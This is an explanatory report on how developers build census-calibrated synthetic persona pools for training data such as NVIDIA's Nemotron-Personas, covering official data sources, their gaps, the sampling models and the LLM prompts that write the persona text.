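# Census-calibrated sampling of synthetic personas for alignment data

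## What a census-calibrated persona pool is and why developers build one

Developers of language models increasingly use other language models to write training data. To keep that data varied, many developers ask the model to write each item from the standpoint of a different invented person. A persona is a short description of one such person, usually with structured attributes such as age, sex, region and occupation. A persona pool is a large set of personas that developers draw from to generate data. A pool is census-calibrated when the shares of its attributes match official population statistics. For example, if a fifth of a country's adults are over 65, about a fifth of the adult personas should be too.

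Developers use these pools to make alignment data, among other things. Alignment data consists of the prompts, responses, preference labels and system messages (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) that shape how a model behaves. The largest open family of these pools is Nemotron-Personas, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with about 53 million personas across seven countries.

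### One record, and what a generator does with it

NVIDIA's *Data Designer Tutorial* lists the fields of a US record. The table below gives those fields illustrative values, starting from a conscientious 62-year-old retired electrician in Pittsburgh, one of the sample people in NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*.

| Part of the record | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Attributes | Male, 62, married, high-school diploma, retired electrician, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania |
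| Personality | Conscientiousness 72, "very high": exceptionally organised and disciplined |
| Persona text | Frank Miller, a retired electrician, keeps every receipt in a labelled binder and reads a contract twice before he signs it. |

Only the top row is based on official statistics. The personality score is a random draw on a scale centred at 50. The language model made up the binder when prompted with the rows above it.

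A generator is a program that sends prompts to a language model and stores the responses. It fills a slot in a fixed template ("Write a question about money that this person might put to an AI assistant") with a different persona each time. Given Frank, the model might write a question about when to start drawing a pension. Given a 24-year-old graduate student in Bengaluru, another of NVIDIA's sample personas, it might write one about stretching a stipend. The method also works for tasks that don't involve opinions. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked for a maths problem and changed only the persona. The model wrote a problem about whether a truck must refuel for a moving-company driver, one about the decay of a compound for a chemical kinetics researcher, and one about the period of two combined sine waves for a musician.

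### Why an unseeded model repeats itself

Sending a language model the same prompt ten thousand times draws ten thousand samples from one probability distribution over responses. If most of the probability sits on a few answers, the extra samples mostly repeat them. Ge and colleagues point out that a model without random sampling gives exactly one item per prompt, and that random sampling usually adds only limited variety. According to NVIDIA, a request such as "Generate 10,000 customer queries" produces many variations on the same handful of implied people.

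Asking a model for variety does not fix this. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) told a model to generate diverse personas and got populations that clustered around stereotypes. The researchers attribute this partly to training from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that raters prefer. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) showed 54 laypeople ten personas written by GPT-4o and ten written by human experts. The participants noted that the generated ones tended to follow stereotypes. Ten personas is a very small sample, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the problem seems to get worse with scale. *PersonaBench* (2025), a test set of synthetic user data, reports heavy duplication when a model fills in blank profile templates, and the duplication grows with the number of users.

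Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put open-ended questions to more than 70 models and found that each model repeated itself and that different models gave strikingly similar answers. In their best-known example, they asked for a metaphor about time, and the responses fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise on 15 newer models and re-examined the original data. They found one dominant answer and a long tail of others, with the river in 80.5% of 750 new responses and the weaver in 13.6%. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They argue that much of the similarity Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same prompt, though they still found a smaller effect in a stricter comparison.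 Nobody in this dispute has collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is still unclear how much more repetitive models are than people.

Persona pools are useful for drawing out the less common answers that a model can already give. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably brought out more variety, and a persona is one way of changing the prompt. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), a model asked for uses of a tin can came up with a broader range when it answered as different personas.

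It is less clear how much *demographic* detail contributes to this. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) had six models generate about 118,000 search queries for a British car marketplace, using nine kinds of prompt. They then trained a small parser, a model that turns a sentence into search filters, on the queries from each kind. On queries from real people, the parser scored 76.0 out of 100 when trained on queries from plain prompts and 79.2 when the prompts included demographic descriptions of British postcodes. Yet those descriptions barely increased the variety of wording, while instructions about sentence form increased it far more. Ventirozos and colleagues also warn that prompt length is a confound, because Kambhatla and colleagues had found that detailed personas added little lexical variety over control prompts of similar length.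 So demographic descriptions helped on this task, but probably not by making the text much more varied.

### From web pages to official statistics

Persona-driven data reached very large scale in 2024, when Ge and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab built Persona Hub. They showed a model passages of web text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. A guideline on injecting children, for example, yielded a pediatric nurse. This method misses people who leave little trace online, such as children or beggars, so they also asked who has a close relationship with each persona, and repeated that step six times. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 personas.

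They also checked whether different personas led to different output. Even pairs of nearly identical personas (similarity 0.9) mostly produced maths problems with a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.75. The problems were more alike when the prompt fixed the topic.

The Allen Institute for AI used the method in *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Its developers said they used personas to avoid "mode collapse", the tendency to fall into repetitive patterns. They drew on about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub to generate prompts for mathematics, coding and instruction following. When they left the persona-based data out of training, the score on IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as writing a fixed number of paragraphs. Coding and competition-maths scores fell by a point or two,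 and grade-school maths did not drop. Because the experiment removed whole datasets at once, it measures the effect of the extra data and provides little evidence about the effect of the personas themselves.

None of this required the personas to resemble a population. A billion personas equal about 13% of humanity in number, but their mix depends on what people post on the web, and the relationship step adds children and beggars without a target for how many to include. That is harmless for maths problems but matters more if the personas are supposed to represent the public.

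*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) was early in tying a persona pool for alignment research to official data. Its 1,586 personas were built from records in the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) followed with 100,000 US records, citing Persona Hub and Tülu 3 as its forerunners. Scale is no longer a constraint. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, most of them neither written by hand nor checked against a real person.

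NVIDIA argues that calibration matters because a model trained on data with the wrong demographic mix picks up the skew, over-representing some groups and getting cultural context wrong. Paglieri and colleagues would rather cover the full range of possible people than match their proportions. They argue that rare users often cause the failures that matter, that a proportional pool contains few of them, and that developers can always resample a pool with full coverage to match a population. This seems right for stress-testing, but data meant to represent a public still needs a source for its proportions.

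### Cells, marginals and joints

"Matching the census" can mean several things, and a small example shows the difference. Take an invented town and sort its adults by age and education:

| | Degree | No degree | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30% | 30% | **60%** |
| 50 and over | 10% | 30% | **40%** |
| All | **40%** | **60%** | **100%** |

Each of the four inner entries is a *cell*, one combination of attributes. Together the cells make up the *joint distribution*. The totals at the edge give the *marginal distributions*, each of which describes one attribute and ignores the other. Here, 60% of adults are under 50, and 40% have a degree. A *conditional distribution* gives the shares inside one group. Among people under 50, 30 out of every 60 have a degree, or 50%. Among people 50 and over, it is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

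If a builder knows only the totals and draws age and education separately, older graduates will make up 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of the pool, 60% more than the town's 10%. A check of the totals would not reveal this error because both marginals still match. With more attributes, the errors can become absurd. NVIDIA gives the example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years.

The obvious remedy is to match the joint distribution, but this quickly gets hard as attributes are added. Ten attributes with five categories each give 5¹⁰ cells, almost ten million, which is more than the six million personas in NVIDIA's US pool. The source data are also scattered across datasets. According to *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), this fragmentation makes it impossible to reconstruct realistic whole people from existing large datasets. Castricato and colleagues used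 microdata, which are anonymised records of individual respondents, because published census tables show little about how attributes combine.

### Two meanings of "population-aligned"

The matching described so far concerns who the personas are. It can be called demographic calibration, which means making the shares of attributes in a pool match official statistics. This is mostly what NVIDIA means by a dataset "aligned to real-world distributions", although its pools also include the randomly drawn personality scores.

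Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, use a similar term for something other than census calibration. They have a model answer a personality questionnaire as each persona, then select personas until the distribution of answers resembles that of a million real respondents. This is response calibration, which means choosing or weighting personas so that their answers match those of real people. It does not require the pool to match census proportions, such as the share of people in each occupation.

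Either can occur without the other. Hu and colleagues gave the questionnaire to six public persona sets, including Nemotron-Personas. All six sets gave answers closer to the human ones than a model with no persona did, but their answers still differed substantially from the human ones.

If half of the town's real older graduates want higher taxes, a pool could have the correct 10% share of older graduates and still have every one of them want higher taxes. The pool would match the table perfectly because the table doesn't include opinions. The question throughout the rest of this report is whether a pool with the right demographics also has the right values.

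A pool that matches the census on demographics may not match the population's values. Demographics only loosely predict what an individual wants, and Castricato and colleagues cite evidence that personal quirks can influence preferences more than group membership does. Some developers who use these pools are careful about this. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant trained on simulated people from NVIDIA's US pool. The assistant's designers state that the demographic attributes are "not treated as ground-truth user preferences" and let preferences emerge in simulated interactions. But a language model also runs those interactions, so the preferences still depend on its assumptions about each person.

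Even a richly varied persona pool may produce rather uniform opinions. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. On a personality questionnaire, nearly every model's answers were more tightly clustered than those of real people, and going from 50 personas to 1,100 barely helped. On moral questions, a persona's assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers. The study had no human answers to the moral questions for comparison, and its personas were deliberately unusual combinations of attributes, not drawn from census data.

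Developers use synthetic personas in simulations, but also to make data that teaches models what people want. In the dataset of Castricato and colleagues, GPT-4 first answers a question without knowing who asked, then rewrites the answer to suit a persona. The dataset records the rewrite as the answer that persona prefers. The resulting training pairs combine American demographics with GPT-4's guesses about what each persona would like.

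NVIDIA invites developers to use *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) to build "AI that understands American culture and values". If the guesses about what some group wants are wrong, such as older people without a degree, a model meant for the whole country will learn those mistakes. Comparing the pool's documentation with the census wouldn't reveal the problem, because the group would still appear in exactly the right proportion.

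## What official statistics record about people and what they leave out

A developer can calibrate a persona pool only on attributes for which population counts exist. For a national pool, these counts come from census tables, survey microdata, labour-force surveys and registers. Each source is detailed on some attributes and coarse on others, so most pools combine several.

### What each source publishes

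A census aims to count everyone, so its tables can describe very small areas. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA-Extended* (2025), for example, spreads a million synthetic people over 29,000 postcode areas. But each census table combines only a few attributes, and some attributes come in very broad groups. India's 2011 census covers 640 districts but sorts workers into just 26 occupation groups, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-India-Extended*.

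Survey microdata have the opposite strengths. The US Census Bureau sends the American Community Survey to a sample of households every year and releases individual records as public-use files. Each row gives one person's age, sex, marital status, education, field of degree and occupation, so a developer can tabulate any combination of these, such as divorced nurses in their fifties. But a single year's file covers only about 1% of the population, and to protect privacy the Bureau gives locations only for areas of at least 100,000 people. Castricato and colleagues used these records, while NVIDIA says it seeded its US pool with aggregated statistics, meaning tables.

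Some microdata cover a narrower group in more depth. Korea's Graduates Occupational Mobility Survey records both what people studied and what job they took. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, used the survey's 2018 wave to audit NVIDIA's pool of Korean personas. But the survey covers graduates only at 18 to 20 months after they finish university, so it provides little information about what engineers do at 50.

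Labour-force surveys supply many of the figures on jobs. Korea's statistics office publishes the numbers of men and women in nine major occupation classes. Bae also wanted to separate employees from the self-employed and unpaid family workers, but the public tables combine only two attributes at a time. Korea's 2018 revision of its occupation classification moved security guards from the service class to the elementary (unskilled) class, and call-centre staff from sales to clerical work. A persona pool that relies on the older classification will not match current figures even if nobody has changed jobs.

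Registers are lists that public bodies keep for administrative purposes. Korea's resident register gives the population by province, sex and single year of age, which makes 17 × 2 × 81 = 2,754 cells for ages 19 to 99. Korea's Supreme Court publishes given names by birth year and sex, so in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended* older women tend to have names like Young-sook and younger women names like Jiyoung.

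For other countries, NVIDIA took names from whatever lists were available. The Indian names come from electoral rolls. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Singapore-Extended* (2026) credits the national library's file of names and a register of estate agents, and the company says such lists may not reflect the whole population. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan-Extended* names Myoji-Yurai.net, a website about surnames, as the source of the Japanese names, but NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan* (2025) attributes them to "official public sources". The choice of names matters because the US pool has no field for race or ethnicity, so a persona's name is one of the few clues to ethnic background that the language model receives before it writes a "cultural background" for that person.

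### Six attributes, and where the detail stops

The table below covers the attributes that nearly every pool includes.

| Attribute | What official sources offer | Where the detail stops |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Single years in registers | Labour-force tables often use wide bands, such as 60 and over |
| Sex | Present in every source | No comprehensive figures on gender apart from sex in the US, Japan or Korea |
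| Region | 29,000 postcode areas in the US, 640 districts in India, 252 in Korea, 55 planning areas in Singapore | US microdata stop at areas of 100,000 people |
| Marital status | Four or five categories, by age | Korean figures have no "separated" category; the US and Indian pools do |
| Education | Highest level completed | Japanese tables group degree levels together; field of study is harder to find |
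| Occupation | Over 560 occupations in the US pool | Nine classes by sex in Korea's survey, 26 groups in India's census |

Official figures run out of detail soonest on occupation. NVIDIA expanded India's 26 occupation groups to nearly 3,000 job titles by taking the titles from a 2004 national classification and using a language model to help estimate how each group divides among them. The share of personas in a broad group can therefore come from the census, while the split between the jobs inside it is partly a guess. A user who sees a precise job title in a record cannot tell which part of it comes from a count.

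For Japan, NVIDIA also split degree levels more finely than the national tables do, added business owners and specialised trades, and adjusted for differences in digital literacy between age groups. It lists only the census and the surname website as seed data, so the basis for the digital-literacy adjustment is unclear. These additions probably make the personas more realistic, but they aren't calibrated to the census.

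### Religion

Religion is the census attribute closest to a person's values, and whether a developer can use it depends on the country.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census* (2011), "no person shall be compelled to disclose information relative to his religious beliefs" or to membership in a religious body. Congress added this clause in 1976. Because answering the census is mandatory, the clause keeps religion off the form, but the Census Bureau may still ask about it in voluntary surveys.

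The U.S. Census Bureau has asked people about their religion once on a large scale. Pew Research Center's *Why the U.S. census doesn't ask Americans about their religion* describes how the Bureau put a voluntary question to about 40,000 households in 1957. Two-thirds of people aged 14 and over identified as Protestant and about a quarter as Catholic. Some religious groups objected, partly because they feared that official counts could help a government track minorities, and the Bureau never published its full analysis. An archived Census Bureau page states that the Bureau "is not the source for information on religion."

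More than a third of countries have included religion in their census in recent decades, according to Pew Research Center. India and Singapore both include it. Singapore's government publishes a 2020 census table, *Resident Population Aged 15 Years and Over by Planning Area of Residence*, that breaks religion down by neighbourhood. The extended versions of NVIDIA's Indian and Singaporean persona pools each have a religion field. NVIDIA left that field out of the free, open version of the Indian pool, along with names and the religious, financial and healthcare personas, even though the census could have supplied the religion data.

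Even when the census records a person's religion, it supplies only a label. A Singaporean record might contain the word "Buddhism", and a language model then writes the religious persona, which NVIDIA describes as covering "beliefs, practices, values, and influence of faith on personal decision-making". The share of Buddhists can be exactly right while the model makes all of them equally devout. NVIDIA also says it took care not to reinforce socio-economic stereotypes about ethnicity and religion, but doesn't explain how. If it did this by weakening the link between religion and occupation, the pool deliberately departs from Singapore's joint distribution. That might be reasonable, but users should know about it.

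A model can still write religion into the text when personas have no religion field. For example, it can make an American persona a member of a church choir, and the pool has no target for how many choir members there should be.

### No census records values

Censuses do not record what people think about abortion, immigration, taxes, obedience or children's duties to their parents. Many of the objections to asking about religion would presumably apply to these topics too.

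The Korean pool shows that official data can describe people in detail without covering their opinions. NVIDIA drew on health check-up records from the national insurer, a food-consumption survey, and official figures on travel and leisure. The extended records have fields for waist size, blood pressure, blood sugar, smoking, drinking, housing and income, but none for religion or politics.

Figures on values come from separate, much smaller surveys. In the US, the General Social Survey has included religion questions since 1972, and Pew Research Center asked more than 35,000 people about their beliefs and social and political views in both 2007 and 2014. The World Values Survey covers many countries and repeats its questions over time. The Korean General Social Survey interviews about 1,500 people per wave, according to Bae.

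Those sample sizes limit how finely a developer can divide the population. Splitting 1,500 Koreans by sex, five age bands and 17 provinces gives 170 cells with an average of about nine people each. That is too few to estimate a group's views on taxation, and adding education and occupation would make the cells even smaller. A pool of a million personas can have thousands in the same cell, but the extra personas add no information about what that group believes.

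### Who the counts miss

Census takers miss some people and count others twice. The US Census Bureau measures both errors with its follow-up Post-Enumeration Survey, and the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes the method. The Bureau interviews people in a sample of blocks and matches them to the census records for the same blocks. If interviewers find 100 people in some group and 90 of them have a census record, the census probably reached about 90% of the group, so 900 valid census records imply roughly 1,000 people. This works only if the people the census misses are no harder than others for interviewers to find. People in wary groups may avoid both the census and the interviewers, so the true undercount for those groups may be larger than the estimate.

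The 2020 census undercounted the U.S. population by a net 0.24%, or 782,000 people, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Errors for different groups partly cancel out in that total. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) reports net undercounts of 5.64% for Native Americans living on reservations, 4.99% for Hispanic people, 3.30% for Black people and 2.79% for children under five, and net overcounts of 1.64% for non-Hispanic white people and 2.62% for Asian people.

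Because the 2020 census undercounted Hispanic people, a pool that matched it perfectly would have about 19 Hispanic personas for every 20 it should have. This error is modest compared with those a language model can make about the same people, but it consistently affects the same groups. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists Black and Hispanic people, renters, and men aged 18 to 49 among the groups that every census from 1990 to 2020 undercounted.

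Census coverage errors also vary by state. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Coverage Estimates From the Post-Enumeration Survey* (2022) reports statistically significant undercounts in six states. Arkansas had the largest, at 5.04%, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.40% to 8.68%. The survey covers only people in households, so it provides no estimate for prisons, nursing homes or student dormitories.

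Other people are missing because of how officials or developers define the population:

- **Children.** NVIDIA's pools contain only adults, from 18 in most countries and from 19 in Korea. The undercount of small children therefore doesn't affect them directly, but developers can't use these pools to represent teenagers, who also use AI systems.
- **Foreign residents.** Singapore's "resident" figures cover citizens and permanent residents, and roughly three in ten people living there are neither. Bae notes that the official labour-force figures also leave out foreign domestic workers. A pool built on them would have almost no migrant construction workers or live-in maids.
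- **Citizens abroad.** A census generally counts people where they live, so emigrants drop out of their home country's tables.
- **Soldiers.** Korea's labour-force survey excludes them, in a country with conscription.

Official statistics can also be out of date. India completed its last census in 2011, so the figures behind the Indian pool are 15 years old. Every Indian now aged 18 to 32 was a child at the time. Telangana wasn't yet a state, so NVIDIA had to reconstruct the state's figures from the districts that later formed it. The company acknowledges the "current staleness of data" on the card.

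### Comparing the source lists

A dataset card is the page where a developer documents a dataset. This table compares what NVIDIA discloses for six countries in its dataset cards and announcements, including *Nemotron-Personas-Brazil* (2026).

| Pool | Population figures | Names | Religion field |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | Census Bureau and Bureau of Labor Statistics | Academic dataset from 2023 | No |
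| Korea | Statistics office, health insurer, food survey, private data from NAVER Cloud | Supreme Court | No |
| Japan | National census | Surname website | No |
| Brazil | Census and labour data from the national statistics institute | Not named in the announcement | None mentioned |
| India | 2011 census | Electoral rolls | Extended version only |
| Singapore | "2024 census" | Library name file, estate-agent register | Yes, in the extended version |

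Singapore's entry is odd because the country held its last full census in 2020. The card may refer to later population estimates, but anyone checking the pool has to guess the source.

The Korean list raises a more serious problem because some of the seed data is private. NVIDIA's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026) credits NAVER Cloud, a Korean technology firm, with contributing "seed data and domain expertise". The seed list for the extended version names only the four public bodies. Bae counts the NAVER data as a fifth source for the open version but could not audit it. The data may have had little influence on the pool, but nobody outside the two companies can tell which attributes it shaped. The claim "based on official statistics" is therefore only partly checkable for Korea, even though the country's public figures are unusually good.

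### Which population to match

Even with perfect figures, a developer has to decide whom the pool should represent. The usual choice is a country's residents, because public statistics cover them in the most detail and because the AI systems used in a country affect the people who live there, whatever their citizenship.

Sampling citizens instead of residents can make sense when the data represent a public that makes decisions. For example, a government that wants its assistant to handle political topics in a way voters would accept might reasonably draw personas from the electorate. That would include citizens abroad, although official figures on them are usually poor, and exclude migrants who depend on the same public services.

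A third option is to match the people who use the model. NVIDIA argues that personas should "span the actual population it'll be deployed against", which sounds like matching users, though its pools match national populations. Users probably differ from the census in age, education and income. Matching them makes sense for testing a product, because it focuses the testing on the most common kinds of user. But no census counts a model's users, so the developer would have to rely on private logs. Matching users can also be self-reinforcing. If a model serves older people badly, some of them will stop using it, and the next pool will contain fewer of them.

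Finally, a developer who sells one model everywhere could match the world's adults. Giving every person equal weight is hard to object to in principle, but Singapore would get about seven personas in every 10,000, and a model trained on so few would probably learn little about the country. NVIDIA's collection is far from world proportions. Its catalogue page now also lists El Salvador, Vietnam and Belgium, but not China or any African country. Korea and the US have a million records each, although the US has more than six times as many people, so a developer who samples evenly from both gives each Korean proportionally more weight than each American.

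Residents seem the best default population for data meant to represent a country, while users seem better for finding a product's failures. The developer should state which population they chose and the reference date, because both affect the measured match of the finished pool.

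## How a census table becomes a written persona

A developer who has chosen a population and collected its tables still has to turn the counts into individual personas. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) describe the software NVIDIA uses to build its persona pools in *NeMo Data Designer*. They report that when NVIDIA had a language model generate personas alone, it failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages. It also failed on patterns such as education by place and sex. On its card for the US pool, NVIDIA says that a model alone typically produces ages in a bell curve, whereas real American ages form a lopsided pyramid that bulges at the ages of people born when birth rates were high.

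NVIDIA has an interest in this result, and it tested models from 2025. Still, the failure fits the way an unseeded model repeats its most likely answers. If the most probable adult is about 40, most of the people it generates will be about 40. A current model that could read the census table and run code could probably draw the right ages, but the accuracy would then come from the table.

NVIDIA's pipeline draws a personality at random and a demographic record before it calls a language model. It then calls the model twice, once to write the person's background and once to write the persona texts.

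### Stage 1: drawing a personality

NVIDIA starts with the Big Five, the traits that most personality questionnaires measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, the software draws a score from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. It raises scores below 20 to 20 and lowers scores above 80 to 80, which affects about three draws in a thousand. It then uses one fixed table to convert the score into a label and another to convert the label into a stock description.

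The table below lists the labels, the share of personas the bell curve implies for each, and a summary of NVIDIA's descriptions for openness.

| Score | Label | Implied share | Description for openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Very low | 7% | Prefers routine; "traditional in thinking" |
| 35–44 | Low | 24% | Prefers structure; practical |
| 45–54 | Average | 38% | Likes both new ideas and established methods |
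| 55–64 | High | 24% | Curious; open to unconventional thinking |
| 65–80 | Very high | 7% | Imaginative; strongly drawn to novelty and abstract concepts |

The prompts contain only the descriptions. NVIDIA reasons that a language model writes more nuanced text from a phrase such as "highly conscientious" than from a score of 72.

NVIDIA's worked example labels an openness score of 67 "high" and an agreeableness score of 55 "average", but according to its own table they should be "very high" and "high". This is probably a mistake in the documentation. The extended edition of a pool includes both the scores and the labels, so anyone who has it can check.

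The draw of Big Five scores most likely ignores age and sex, since NVIDIA publishes one bell curve for everybody. When NVIDIA announced the first release in 2025, it also attributed personality statistics to the graphical model behind the demographic records. But Greco and colleagues describe the personality descriptions as a separate input, and NVIDIA notes in its tutorial that its graphical-model library handles demographics, not Big Five scoring.

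Personality varies between groups and correlates with political views. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which women scored higher than men on neuroticism, and in which people high in openness and low in conscientiousness leaned towards green parties. A persona pool that draws everyone's trait scores from the same bell curve can't reproduce the difference between men and women.

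NVIDIA's draw also spreads some values evenly across the country. It assigns "traditional in thinking," a vague statement about values, to 7% of 20-year-olds in Boston and 7% of 80-year-olds in rural Alabama, without using census data.

### Stage 2: drawing a demographic record

A probabilistic graphical model is a set of linked conditional probability tables from which a program can draw whole records. NVIDIA builds one for each country from census tables, administrative records and public surveys. It describes these models as proprietary in its dataset cards, but has since open-sourced the library that runs them and a worked US example. The simplified illustration below follows the assumption about occupation stated in the US card.

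The joint distribution of sex (S), age (A), location (L), education (E), marital status (M) and occupation (O) can be written as a chain in which each attribute is conditioned on all the ones before it: P(S, A, L, E, M, O) = P(S) P(A | S) P(L | S, A) P(E | S, A, L) P(M | S, A, L, E) P(O | S, A, L, E, M), where the bar means "given".

P(S, A, L, E, M, O) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(L | S, A) × P(E | S, A, L) × P(M | S, A, L, E) × P(O | S, A, L, E, M)

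This is exact, but the last table needs a separate row for every combination of the other five attributes. A graphical model shortens some of the tables:

P(S, A, L, E, M, O) ≈ P(S) × P(A | S) × P(L | S, A) × P(E | S, A, L) × P(M | S, A) × P(O | S, A, E)

Marital status now depends only on sex and age, and occupation only on sex, age and education.

To draw a person, the program works through the tables from left to right. In each table, it finds the row that matches the traits drawn so far, lays that row's categories end to end on a line from 0 to 100, and picks the category where a random number lands. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the program could arrive at Frank Miller, the retired electrician from Pittsburgh.

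| Attribute | Row | Shares in that row (%) | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | All adults | Male 49, female 51 | 31 | Male |
| Age | Men | 18–34: 30, 35–54: 33, 55–64: 16, 65 and over: 21 | 70 | 55–64 |
| Location | Men aged 55–64 | Pittsburgh area 0.7, elsewhere 99.3 | 0.4 | Pittsburgh area |
| Education | Men aged 55–64 in the Pittsburgh area | No diploma 6, high-school diploma 36, some college 27, degree 31 | 22 | High-school diploma |
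| Marital status | Men aged 55–64 | Never married 14, married 66, divorced or separated 16, widowed 4 | 50 | Married |
| Occupation | Men aged 55–64 with a high-school diploma | Retired electrician 0.8, working electrician 1.4, other 97.8 | 0.5 | Retired electrician |

One more draw within the age band makes him 62. The probability of this combination is the product of the six shares, 0.49 × 0.16 × 0.007 × 0.36 × 0.66 × 0.008, or about one in a million. A pool of a million records should contain about one man like Frank.

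Conditional tables make the records believable. On the card for the Korean pool, NVIDIA reports that more than 95% of personas aged 19 to 24 have never married, 78% of those in their late 50s are married, and 66% of those in their late 80s are widowed. A program that drew marital status from the national total would make 20-year-olds widowed as often as 85-year-olds. Education similarly varies by location. About 33% of the Korean personas have at least a bachelor's degree, but 49% of those in Sejong do, because many government offices moved there.

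### The independence assumptions

A builder who drops an attribute from a table makes an independence assumption, namely that the attribute adds no information once the remaining ones are known.

Builders make these assumptions to keep the number of cells manageable. With 2 sexes, 10 age bands, 50 states, 7 education levels, 5 marital statuses and 560 occupations, the full joint distribution has 19.6 million cells. The shortened chain needs only about 86,500 entries.

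NVIDIA gives an example of its assumptions on several cards. The table shows three, with an illustration of what each implies.

| Pool | Disclosed assumption | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| USA | Occupation doesn't depend on postcode, given education, age and sex | A 45-year-old man with a high-school diploma is as likely to fish for a living in Kansas as on the coast of Alaska |
| Japan | Occupation doesn't depend on education, given prefecture and sex | A man who left school at 18 is as likely to be a doctor as a graduate from the same prefecture |
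| Korea | Sex, income, education and field of study each affect detailed occupation separately | A computing degree raises the odds of a software job by the same factor for women and men |

The US assumption seems fairly mild, since location still affects occupation through education. The Japanese one is hard to accept, because it implies that if half the men in a prefecture had degrees, half of its male doctors would have no degree. NVIDIA may have applied the assumption less literally than the card suggests.

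For the Korean dataset, NVIDIA states that when the model assigns detailed occupations, the demographic factors "are assumed to independently influence outcomes", and that it does not model interactions such as "the combined effect of sex and major". An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 2% of Korean workers are software developers, including 3% of men and 1% of women, and the figure among computing graduates is 20%. A builder who treats sex and degree as separate multipliers would multiply the base rate by 0.5 for women, by 1.5 for men, and by 10 for computing graduates. Women with computing degrees then get a rate of 2% × 0.5 × 10 = 10%, and men with computing degrees get 2% × 1.5 × 10 = 30%.

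But part of the overall gap probably exists because fewer women study computing. Women with the degree might become developers almost as often as men, say 18% against 21%. The model counts that part of the gap twice, once when it assigns the degree and again when it assigns the job. The pool ends up with too few female developers even though every figure the builder used was correct.

NVIDIA gives three reasons on the Korean card for accepting such assumptions: the limits of public data, how up to date the data are, and the practical constraints of the graphical model. These are good reasons, because public tables combine few attributes and surveys include few people from small groups. Estimating an interaction from a handful of people would replace a predictable error with random noise.

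Whether the tradeoff is acceptable depends on the use. A few implausible personas, such as fishermen in Kansas, don't matter to a developer who wants varied customer queries, but one who wants to represent women in Korean engineering should first check the pool against an official table that combines sex, degree and job.

### Stages 3 and 4: two calls to a language model

Once Frank's record and personality are fixed, the software sends both to a language model. NVIDIA uses a structured request, which requires the model to fill a fixed set of fields. The fields cover Frank's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies, with the skills and hobbies repeated as lists. The prompt contains his name, sex, age, occupation, location and five personality descriptions, along with an instruction to let the personality influence what the model writes.

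In its standing instructions for this call, NVIDIA asks the model for specific, mutually consistent details and tells it to "avoid stereotypes while acknowledging cultural influences". The advice is reasonable, but it leaves the model to distinguish cultural influences from stereotypes.

The last stage is another structured call that produces nine descriptions of the person, made up of seven personas (professional, finance, healthcare, sports, arts, travel and culinary), a one-sentence summary and a paragraph-length portrait. The finance persona covers saving, spending and the person's relationship with money. The healthcare persona covers specific health conditions and how the person behaves as a patient.

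In the prompt that NVIDIA prints for this stage, age is the only item taken directly from the census record. The rest is either text from the previous call or one of the five personality descriptions. The prompt for Frank's finance persona includes his marriage, his home in Pittsburgh and his past work as an electrician only if the previous call mentioned them. His name must come from that call's text too, because the instructions require it in every description but the prompt has no slot for it. The instructions also tell the model to convey cultural heritage through practices and traditions, without mentioning it directly.

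Frank's personality, by contrast, goes straight into both calls, so the random draw may well shape the finished text more than the census does. This is an inference from the prompts, but it would be easy to test by redrawing his personality many times with his record fixed, then varying his record with his personality fixed, and comparing how much the text changes in each case.

The choice of language model probably matters too, and NVIDIA has changed it over time and between countries. The first US release used models from the French company Mistral. The current US and Japanese cards list GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the Korean card lists Google's Gemma 4. If Korean personas turn out thriftier than American ones, the difference could come from the countries or from the models.

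Writing the personas can also change the pool's demographics. According to Greco and colleagues, the software deletes a person's row if the call to the language model fails permanently. They warn that filtering can remove rare cases and skew a dataset that started out balanced. A few random failures would do no harm, but if the model more often refused to describe certain kinds of people, or garbled their descriptions, those people would become scarcer in the pool.

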